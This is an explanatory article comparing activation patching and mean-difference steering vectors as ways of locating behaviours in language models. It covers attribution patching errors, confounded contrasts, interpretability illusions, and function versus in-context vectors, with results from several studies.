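# Causal Patching and Mean Activation Differences as Ways of Locating a Behavior in a Language Model

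## What activation patching and mean differences compute

In language model research, localization means working out which internal parts of a model produce a particular behavior, such as recalling a fact, refusing a request or agreeing with a user who is wrong. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks from their internal computations. Researchers do much of this work with two families of methods. Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. Mean-difference methods run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the internal states within each set and subtract one average from the other. Researchers can add the resulting vector to the model's internal state to push its behavior one way or the other.

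*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists patching among the methods for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behavior, and adding mean-difference vectors among the methods for changing the behavior. Many studies, however, also treat the vector as a finding about the model, the direction along which the model represents the behavior. Anyone who then picks a best layer for that vector is also making a claim about where the behavior is located.

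### The parts of a transformer

The models discussed here are transformers, which split their input into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, which a stack of layers updates one layer at a time. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

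Each layer adds two kinds of output. Attention heads move information between positions: a head reads the residual stream at the current token and earlier ones, and adds its output to the stream at the current token. An MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position independently of the others. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \sum_h a^{(\ell,h)} + m^{(\ell)}$$

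Here $x^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $a^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP block. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a normalizing step turns the logits into probabilities.

A component is any part of this network that a researcher can intervene on separately, such as a head, an MLP block, or a whole layer. An activation is the vector that a component produces at a given position during a given run. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can replace one head's output without changing those of the other heads in that layer, as in activation patching, or add a vector that no component produced, as in steering with a mean-difference vector.

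### Patching one pair of prompts

Both methods start from contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that should differ only in the behavior or concept under study. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains activation patching with a standard example, the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A capable model continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Rome". Activation patching runs the model three times.

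1. In the source run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the target run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the source run. Everything downstream of that component then recomputes.

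Zhang and Nanda call the source run "clean" and the target run "corrupted", and much of the literature follows them. In their browser tool, Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer 20 state above the token "Tower" into a Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". A shift toward "Paris" means that the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum.

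The size of the change is the indirect effect of the component. For a component $c$ and an output score $F$, it is

$$\mathrm{IE}(c) = F(\text{target prompt, with } c \text{ set to its source value}) - F(\text{target prompt})$$

A common choice for $F$ is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divide the effect by the gap between the source run and the target run, so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the source behavior. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the source run, −3 in the target run and 1 in the patched run. The raw effect is 4 and the full gap is 8, so the component scores 0.5. The choice of score and the method of corrupting the prompt can both change the result.

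The term "indirect effect" comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) brought it to language models. In the textbook example, a drug gives patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The aspirin is a mediator because part of the drug's total effect runs through it. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators. On the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this increase is the total effect of the word. To find a single neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it would have had with "man". They measured effects as proportional changes in the ratio,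 while later work mostly uses plain differences. Relatively few components accounted for much of the effect, which makes localization seem worth attempting.

A single patch gives little information, so researchers repeat the third run for every component of interest and average the effects over many prompt pairs. This gives each component a score, and researchers then choose a cutoff to decide which components count. In one sweep over attention heads, Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected when its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Each component needs its own run, so the amount of computation grows with the number of components. For large models, many researchers instead use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients.

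Activations can also be averaged before patching. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes a version of this for tasks that a model picks up from examples in its prompt, such as giving antonyms. The clean prompts pair words correctly (hot with cold, big with small). The corrupted prompts scramble the pairs, so that "house" goes with "cold", leaving no pattern to follow. The patch replaces a head's activation on a corrupted prompt with its mean activation over the clean prompts, and the indirect effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the right antonym. Function vectors, which add up the average outputs of the heads with the largest indirect effects, came from this version.

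### Restoring an activation and corrupting one

The Colosseum prompt alone gives "Rome", but patching in an activation from the Eiffel Tower run restores "Paris". This shows that the activation was sufficient to produce "Paris", given everything else in the Colosseum run. The opposite experiment overwrites one activation in the Eiffel Tower run with its value from the Colosseum run. If "Paris" then disappears, the original activation was necessary.

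These tests can disagree, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains why with a toy circuit (a subset of components that together carry out a task). Suppose component C gives the right answer only when A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behavior. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A is enough, while corrupting A changes nothing because B still supplies the signal. Transformers contain both arrangements. A later head may depend on an earlier one, and some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones. The guide cites an estimate that backup heads compensate for about 70% of the lost contribution, so corrupting an important head can have only a modest effect.

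Restoring can also give a late layer a high score when the decisive step happened much earlier, so a ranking of layers may not show where a computation happens. The guide describes a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps: a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the answer, because its saved value already reflects the head's copying in the source run. Restoring the head alone does not, since the word "Peace" is still missing.

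What patching can find also depends on how the two prompts differ. The guide pairs the Colosseum prompt with several others. If the second prompt is about the Louvre, patching traces the landmark and the recall of its location. If it is an Italian translation of the first, patching finds where the model keeps track of language. If it asks for the country instead of the city, patching finds the components that select which attribute to recall. Components that behave identically in both runs score zero, however much the answer depends on them, because overwriting an activation with an equal one changes nothing.

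### Mean differences and steering

A mean-difference vector needs many contrast pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. The researchers append one letter to make the positive prompt and the other to make the negative prompt, run the model on both, and take the residual stream at the position of the letter. The vector for layer $\ell$ is

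$$v^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{(\ell)}(p_i^{+}) - h^{(\ell)}(p_i^{-})\right)$$

where $p_i^{+}$ and $p_i^{-}$ are the two prompts of pair $i$ and $h^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream. With equal numbers of prompts on each side this equals the average over all positive prompts minus the average over all negative ones, so the method also works on two unpaired sets. Panickssery and colleagues preferred close pairs because whatever the two prompts share drops out of the subtraction.

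Steering then adds the vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha\, v^{(\ell)}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. At $\alpha = 1$, adding the vector at the layer and position it came from moves the average negative activation exactly to the average positive one. A negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. In Llama 2 13B Chat, steering at layer 13 with a strength of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, the one that accepts correction or change, from 0.57 to 0.83, and a strength of −1 lowered it to 0.45. However, the sycophancy vector, which should have made the model more inclined to agree with the user, lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Panickssery and colleagues also found that large strengths reduced the quality of generated text, so they used a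 limited range.

The formula does not specify token positions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses separate symbols for the position where the researcher reads the activations and the position where the researcher adds the vector. Panickssery and colleagues read the activations at the answer letter and add the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, also read at the letter but add at the opening parenthesis just before it. In free-text responses, no single token holds the answer, so Hundia and colleagues compared three alternatives: the average over the response, its last token, and the last token before the response begins. A behavior therefore has many mean-difference vectors, one for each combination of layer and reading position.

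Overwriting the residual stream $t$ at some position in the target run with the value $s$ from the source run is the same as adding $s - t$. This kind of patch is therefore steering at strength 1 with the difference from one pair. The mean difference $v^{(\ell)}$ averages these differences over many pairs, and differences that vary from pair to pair tend to cancel. Patching measures how each difference changes the model's answer, but computing $v^{(\ell)}$ doesn't involve any output score.

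### A ranking of places and a direction at every place

Patching gives one number per component, which can be used to rank the components, but it does not give a general direction that a researcher could apply to a new prompt. A mean difference gives a vector at every layer, even layers that have nothing to do with the behavior, and does not rank the layers. A researcher using mean differences therefore needs another rule for choosing among layers, whether to say where the behavior is located or only to decide where to steer.

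The most direct way to choose a layer is to try them all. Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and kept the layer with the largest effect on held-out questions, which was layer 13 or one of its neighbors in the 7B model and usually 14 or 15 in the 13B model. Such a sweep measures the effect on the output and ranks the layers much as patching does, though the ranking applies to one vector per layer at the strengths tested. It also takes many runs. Hundia and colleagues swept 22 layers at 5 strengths, which makes 110 steered runs for each behavior in each model. The usual shortcut is to steer at the middle layer, but this can fail. In a demonstration in Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering at the middle layer had no effect on two small models, while steering at a layer that Billa chose by applying the model's final matrix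 to intermediate states redirected the completions of both.

Class separation offers another way to avoid the full sweep. Hundia and colleagues project every training activation onto the line through the two class averages and ask how far apart the classes lie relative to their spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}^{+} - \text{mean}^{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}^{+} + \text{var}^{-})}}$$

The score needs no runs beyond those that built the vector. Across five multiple-choice behaviors and three models, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ recovered a median of 83% of the gain available from the best layer in the full sweep. Testing the top three layers and keeping the best recovered 97%, using 15 steered runs instead of the sweep's 110. Some cases fell well below these medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the full sweep raised the share of answers showing the behavior from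 0.36 to 0.80, while the highest-$d'$ layer reached only 0.48 and the top three reached 0.66. Choosing layers by $d'$ works well for saving computation, but it gives weaker evidence about where a behavior arises, because $d'$ measures how well two sets of prompts separate, and they may separate for reasons other than the behavior.

A similar caution applies to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. The mean-difference vector can serve as a probe if a high projection of an activation onto it is treated as a sign of the behavior. Being able to decode a property from a component does not show that the component causes anything, so a probe's accuracy alone is not a sound basis for choosing where to steer. Vig and colleagues objected to probes because a representation may contain information the model never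 uses, and Zhang and colleagues repeat the point in their survey.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested how much this matters by choosing layers both ways in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. For detection, they picked the layer where a mean-difference probe best separated the two classes. For steering, they picked the five neighboring layers where adding the vector most changed the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript showed the behavior.

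| Behavior | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| High-stakes situations | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

The two rules agree for deception, but for the other two behaviors the best probe layer comes nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block, in a 32-layer model. The steering result itself also depends on how it is measured. On real conversations unlike the training data, the high-stakes vector at strength 2 moved the yes-or-no verdict by more than the gap between the classes, but when a language model graded the steered model's text, the score rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

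Results in speech models vary similarly. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) reports that, for speaker sex or gender in the speech recognizer Whisper, probe accuracy and steering benefit had a rank correlation of almost exactly zero across layers. Probe accuracy peaked at layer index 9 and steering benefit at 23. For speaker age in another speech model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the peaks were one layer apart. Probe accuracy therefore seems able to narrow the search in some settings, but you can't tell which ones from the accuracy alone. A vector can also fail at a layer for reasons largely unrelated to whether the layer represents the concept. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with probe weights at one well-chosen layer left behavior unchanged because the shift faded within a few layers. When steering was applied over a range of layers, the shift lasted through to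 the output.

A researcher can also use patching to choose where to intervene and a mean difference to get the direction. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, patches the residual stream at every layer, picks the layer with the strongest causal effect, and extracts a steering vector there. This is sensible, but it assumes that the layer where replacing the whole activation has the strongest effect is also a good layer for adding one averaged direction.

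### Three questions for any localization

Both methods locate a behavior using a particular set of prompts, and the result may not carry over to new ones. *How to use and interpret activation patching* says that a patching result doesn't show how the model behaves on other prompts. Mean differences have the same limit. Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on pairs in which only the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. The best probe scored 0.992 on new scenarios with the same structure, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No probe scored above 0.706 on scenarios where the answers themselves differed.

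A contrast is confounded when something besides the target, such as topic, format or answer label, changes along with it. A confound affects patching and mean differences differently, because only patching measures how the extra difference changes an output score.

Repeating an analysis with fresh pairs from the same source, a different output score or a different reading position may or may not recover the same heads, layer or direction, even if the new procedure is equally reasonable. Two patching analyses agree if they rank similar components near the top. Two mean-difference analyses agree if their vectors point in similar directions and the rule for choosing among the vectors selects similar layers.

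## How a confounded contrast affects each calculation

Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents refusal, but all the harmful prompts are about chemistry and all the harmless ones are about gardening. The difference in mean activations between the two sets will reflect the topic as well as refusal. Whether the patching effect also reflects the topic depends on the output score, as a simple approximation to that effect shows.

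### Patching as a weighted difference

Let $t$ be a component's activation in the target run, $s$ its activation in the source run, and $d = s - t$ the change that a patch makes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output score $F$ with respect to that activation, taken at $t$. Each coordinate of $g$ gives the rate at which the score rises as that coordinate of the activation rises. For small changes,

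$$\mathrm{IE}(c) \approx g \cdot d = \sum_j g_j d_j$$

This estimate is called attribution patching. A single backward pass gives the gradient at every component, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score all the components on one pair of prompts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the saving with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

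Averaging over many pairs splits the estimate in two:

$$\overline{g \cdot d} = \bar{g} \cdot \bar{d} + \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(g_j, d_j)$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean-difference vector for that component. Patching therefore starts from the same differences as the mean-difference method, but weights each coordinate by the gradient of the score with respect to it, so a coordinate with zero gradient contributes nothing, however much it changed.

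The weighting can discard most of the difference. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measured the angle between the mean change and the gradient at the last residual-stream state before the output. In 13 models, on tasks where every pair contrasts the same two answers, the median angle was 79.7°. At that angle, only about 18% of the mean change's length lies along the gradient, the direction that affects the choice between the two answers.

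The covariance term matters when the same internal signal raises the score of different answers in different prompts. Suppose a coordinate rises by 1 in half of the pairs, where its gradient is 2, and falls by 1 in the other half, where its gradient is −2. Every patch raises the score by 2, but the mean difference is zero. Something like this can happen in indirect object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces Mary and John, John hands something over, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. Tanyel and Ayvaz left this task out of their mean-difference comparison because the type of sentence doesn't determine which name is the answer.

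In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied behaviors such as backtracking, where a model abandons one approach to a problem and tries another. They computed a mean difference at every layer of three reasoning models and multiplied it by the gradient of a score for how far the next-token distribution shifts. They then chose the layer with the largest average effect, leaving out some early layers. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this was layer 12 for all four behaviors they steered.

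### When the gradient estimate fails

Attribution patching assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from $t$ to $s$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\mathrm{IE}(c) - g \cdot d = \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which describes how the gradient itself changes. The error is therefore largest when the activation changes a lot or when the rest of the network responds to it in a strongly curved way. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the component's own activation function says almost nothing about this. Its correlation with the curvature of the full downstream response was only 0.04.

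The estimate was compared with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. A GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate. Adding the curvature term moved it up to 12th. However, the correction can overshoot when the activation change is very large. On indirect object identification in Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

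Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the estimate misses important components. First, an attention head may already put nearly all of its attention on one token, so a small change to its input has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though replacing the input outright can move the attention to another token. Second, a component's effects through different paths may nearly cancel. If a component raises the score by 10 through one path and lowers it by 9 through another, its true effect is 1, but an estimate of −10 for the second path makes the total zero.

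Reported agreement between the estimate and real patching varies widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) scored the connections between components and found an $R^2$ of 0.27, with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.983 for attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B on a pattern-completion task, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker agreement at the first and last layers.

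Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimate as a filter and then actually patching the highest-ranked components, which reveals any that were scored too high. To look for components that were wrongly scored near zero, they patch random subsets of the rest. An attribution score near zero is therefore weaker evidence that the output doesn't depend on a suspected confound than a measured patching effect near zero would be.

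### A confound the score ignores and one it rewards

Suppose a model has two components. Component A carries the concept under study and rises by 1 between the two prompts of every pair. Component B carries the topic, which the researcher failed to hold constant, and rises by 4. The score is a simple sum, so the gradient estimate is exact.

| Component | Change | Patching effect when the score is 3A | Patching effect when the score is 3A + 2B |
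|---|---|---|---|
| A (concept) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B (topic) | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The mean difference is (1, 4) under both scores because it is calculated without using the score. B changes more than A, so it ranks first by size of change. When the score is 3A, the useful direction is (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the mean difference is $1/\sqrt{17}$, or about 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Patching ranks A and B correctly for this score, giving 3 for A and 0 for B.

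Steering with (1, 4) would still raise the score by 3, as much as steering with (1, 0). A researcher who looked only at the score would miss that the vector also shifts the topic by 4.

When the score is 3A + 2B, the topic also affects the tokens that the researcher scores. Patching then ranks B first with 8 and A second with 3, and more data from the same contrast will not correct this. Patching excludes a confound only if the confound does not affect the score.

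Tanyel and Ayvaz tested a confound in real models and found it harmless. CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks localization methods on 29 language tasks, includes six in which the right next word depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Their pairs also change which noun is used, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz built pairs that changed the noun but not its number. On average these moved the output by 0.00 of the full effect, so changing the noun doesn't distort a patching result on these tasks. They could not separate grammatical number from the plural form of the word, since the two always change together.

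Control pairs like these are a good check whenever a researcher can write them. In the toy model, pairs that change only the topic give an effect of 0 under the score 3A and 8 under 3A + 2B. Answer letters and prompt format are other common confounds to test for.

The choice of score also affects how many confounds influence the result. A logit difference between two answers is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, whereas a score for any shift in the next-token distribution can also respond to topic and wording. Venhoff and colleagues used the broader kind. They skipped early layers whose vectors correlated strongly with token embeddings, the vectors that represent particular words at the model's input, because they judged that those layers mostly captured the words and not the reasoning behavior. Weighting by the gradient had therefore not been enough to remove the confound.

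Balancing the contrast also helps, though more for some calculations than others. Suppose B rises by 4 in half of the pairs and falls by 4 in the rest. The mean difference becomes (1, 0), which is the useful direction, and B's average patching effect under 3A + 2B is zero. But Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each pair's estimate before averaging, so that a component isn't missed because its effects cancel out, and B still scores 8 under that version.

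### Patching along a single direction

In a real model, one component usually carries many things at once. If A and B were two coordinates of the same activation, patching the whole activation would give one number, 3 or 11 depending on the score, and would copy the topic along with the concept. Researchers therefore also patch along a single direction, leaving the rest of the activation as it was. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patch and its approximate effect are

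$$t \leftarrow t + (v \cdot d)\,v, \qquad \text{effect} \approx (g \cdot v)(v \cdot d)$$

The direction $v$ has to overlap with both the change $d$ and the gradient $g$, but different parts of $v$ can provide the two overlaps. With the earlier score 3A, patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinates, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, adds 2.5 to each coordinate and raises the score by 7.5, although copying the entire activation raises it by only 3. The score doesn't depend on the topic coordinate, but the change in topic adds to the size of the patch and pushes A well past its value in the source run. A confound that is harmless in ordinary patching can therefore inflate the result when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect.

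Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an extreme case, which they call an interpretability illusion. In their example, a network copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is zero for every input, so they call it dormant. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, as if the patch had replaced the input, even though the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is unchanged.

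They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They used distributed alignment search to find a signal for which of the two names comes first. This method trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. Values above 100% in the middle column mean that the average patch reversed the model's preference between the names.

| What they patched in layer 8 | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
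|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, while the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. For the MLP direction, the disconnected part is the part that cannot reach the output. For the residual-stream direction, it is the part that three heads known to copy the right name do not read. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction works by activating a dormant pathway and that the residual-stream direction is faithful to the model's normal computation. They found similar MLP directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL,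 where a patch could change the location the model gave for the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction lies in the space that the output ignores, and removing this part eliminates 80% of the effect. With inputs 1 and 5, the output falls from 5 to 1.8. The one direction that should pass the test therefore fails it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the hidden units can make the misleading direction play the role of the faithful one.

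Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. A patch that flips 4.2% of predictions seems to them to have found nothing, and they argue that a percentage reduction in logit difference can be large when behavior hardly changes. For example, if a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that moves the log-odds halfway is significant even if it can't flip the answer alone. On factual recall, Wu and colleagues say that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may just have learned to return the answer it had seen. That criticism doesn't apply to the indirect object results, which Makelov and colleagues measured on new names and sentence templates.

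The objection to the removal test seems right, but the comparison with whole-component patching doesn't depend on that test. Copying the entire MLP activation transfers everything the layer computed about name order, and it slightly increased the model's confidence in its original answer. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any of this information. So the two sides largely agree about what the layer normally does, and the 46.7% reduction is poor evidence that the model represents name order there.

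Tanyel and Ayvaz turned this comparison into a general check. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions have a net effect in the opposite direction. In six small models, directions trained with the usual objective exceeded the whole-activation effect at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Training them to match that effect removed most of the excess. The check has limits. The misleading direction in the three-unit network would pass because it has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful would fail because its effect is 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

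Mean-difference vectors are less prone to this problem because no one trains them to change the output. In the toy model, patching one pair along (1, 4) copies the actual difference and gives 3, the same as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz found nearly the same in real models. On tasks other than indirect object identification, patching along the mean difference gave 0.88 times the total effect of patching the whole activation, while patching along the direction halfway between the mean difference and the gradient gave 2.11 times that total effect.

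## Word mappings and writing style: two vectors tested on the same tasks

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task, such as giving antonyms, from examples in its prompt. Researchers have tried to compress such examples into a vector to add to the residual stream of a model that sees no examples. Function vectors come from the attention heads that most affect the output when patched, whereas in-context vectors come from activation differences between contrasting texts, with no measurement of their effect on the output. Testing both on the same tasks gives a rough idea of what patching adds, although the two vectors differ in other ways.

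### Function vectors

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on antonym prompts with examples and averaged the residual stream at the last token. When they added this average at layer 12 while the model read a new word without examples, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads responsible.

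1. For each task $t$, they run the model on 100 prompts with ten correct example pairs each, and average every head's output at the last token. The average for head $h$ is $\bar{a}_h^{t}$.
2. On 25 prompts with shuffled example answers, they replace each head's output in turn with $\bar{a}_h^{t}$ and record the indirect effect on the correct answer's probability.
3. They average this indirect effect over prompts and tasks, rank the heads and keep a set $\mathcal{A}$ from the top of the ranking. For GPT-J, they keep 10 of 448 heads.
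4. They add up the average outputs of those heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{t}$$

Because step 3 averages over tasks, every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. The shuffled prompts keep the words, the layout and the list of possible answers, and remove only the correct pairing, so contrasting them with correctly paired prompts isolates the pairing fairly well. However, this contrast only affects which heads go into the vector. Todd and colleagues don't subtract the heads' outputs on shuffled prompts, so a function vector is not a mean difference. It keeps whatever the chosen heads output on every ten-example prompt, including any part that reflects the question-and-answer format.

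The vectors were tested on six tasks, using only words that the model got right when given ten examples. The vector was inserted at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

| Added to GPT-J | Accuracy with shuffled examples | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Average residual stream | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |

Selecting heads clearly beats averaging the whole layer, but this doesn't mean it beats a mean difference. The layer average includes everything the prompts have in common, and a subtraction would have removed much of that.

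The vectors also worked in unfamiliar prompts. Across 20 other templates, accuracy without examples averaged 40.0%, compared with 6.2% for the unmodified model, though results varied a lot between templates. With the prompt "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym vector made GPT-J produce an antonym 52.7% of the time, up from 2.4%. Adding a function vector in the last layers had almost no effect, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in later layers and doesn't contain the answer. A fixed shift between word vectors could not produce antonyms, since the same shift would have to turn "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot".

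It may be possible to find suitable heads without patching. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict each head's output from its average attention to the same tokens across a large body of text. They select the heads whose outputs deviate most from this prediction and build the vector from the deviations. This takes a single forward pass, and the vectors transfer about as well as those from heads selected by indirect effect. So the choice of heads seems to matter more than whether they were chosen by patching.

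### In-context vectors

Liu and colleagues introduced in-context vectors. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as principal component analysis on the differences between paired texts, such as a question alone and the same question with its answer. The researcher then adds the result at every token and every layer. A principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and this direction can be quite different from their average.

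How different depends on a detail of the calculation. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $\bar{\delta}$ the mean difference over $k$ pairs. Then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \delta_i \delta_i^{\top} = \bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(\delta)$$

Standard principal component analysis subtracts the mean first, so it uses only the covariance term, which describes how the pairs differ from one another. Without that subtraction, the first component is the leading direction of the whole expression, and it points close to the direction of the mean if the pairs share a large enough shift. For example, the differences (3, 2) and (3, −2) have a mean of (3, 0). The standard method returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the mean, while the uncentered version returns (1, 0).

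Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, note that if every pair differs by the same vector, the standard principal component is undefined because the differences do not vary, but the mean recovers the vector exactly. They also prove that the mean difference minimizes the average squared distance between each steered negative activation and its positive partner. This proof does not directly show how steering affects the model's output, so their experiments are more informative. On multiple-choice questions in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, steering with the mean difference gave the refusing answer an average probability of 87.5%, compared with 64.5% for the principal component of the differences. For corrigibility, the figures were 85.7% and 64.3%.

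An in-context vector is therefore a relative of the mean-difference vector and may perform worse than a plain mean would.

### Six tasks in one model

Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, tested both vectors mainly on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four of the six tasks map one word to another: antonyms, synonyms, capital cities and capitalizing the first letter. The other two concern style. In detoxification, the model should rewrite a toxic sentence politely, and in sentiment transfer it should answer a negative review with positive text.

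Function vectors performed better on all four word tasks, and in-context vectors performed better on both style tasks. The table covers the three tasks with exact scores in Brumley and colleagues' appendix. The detoxification row is for the pretrained Llama 2 7B, without chat training.

| Task | No vector | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | 28.8% | 97.1% | 66.5% |
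| Detoxification | 67.2% | 40.5% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment transfer | 23.8% | 15.4% | 86.5% |

The function vector moved the model in the wrong direction for sentiment. It also did so on average for detoxification, but the standard deviation there was 33.1 points, so the direction is much less certain.

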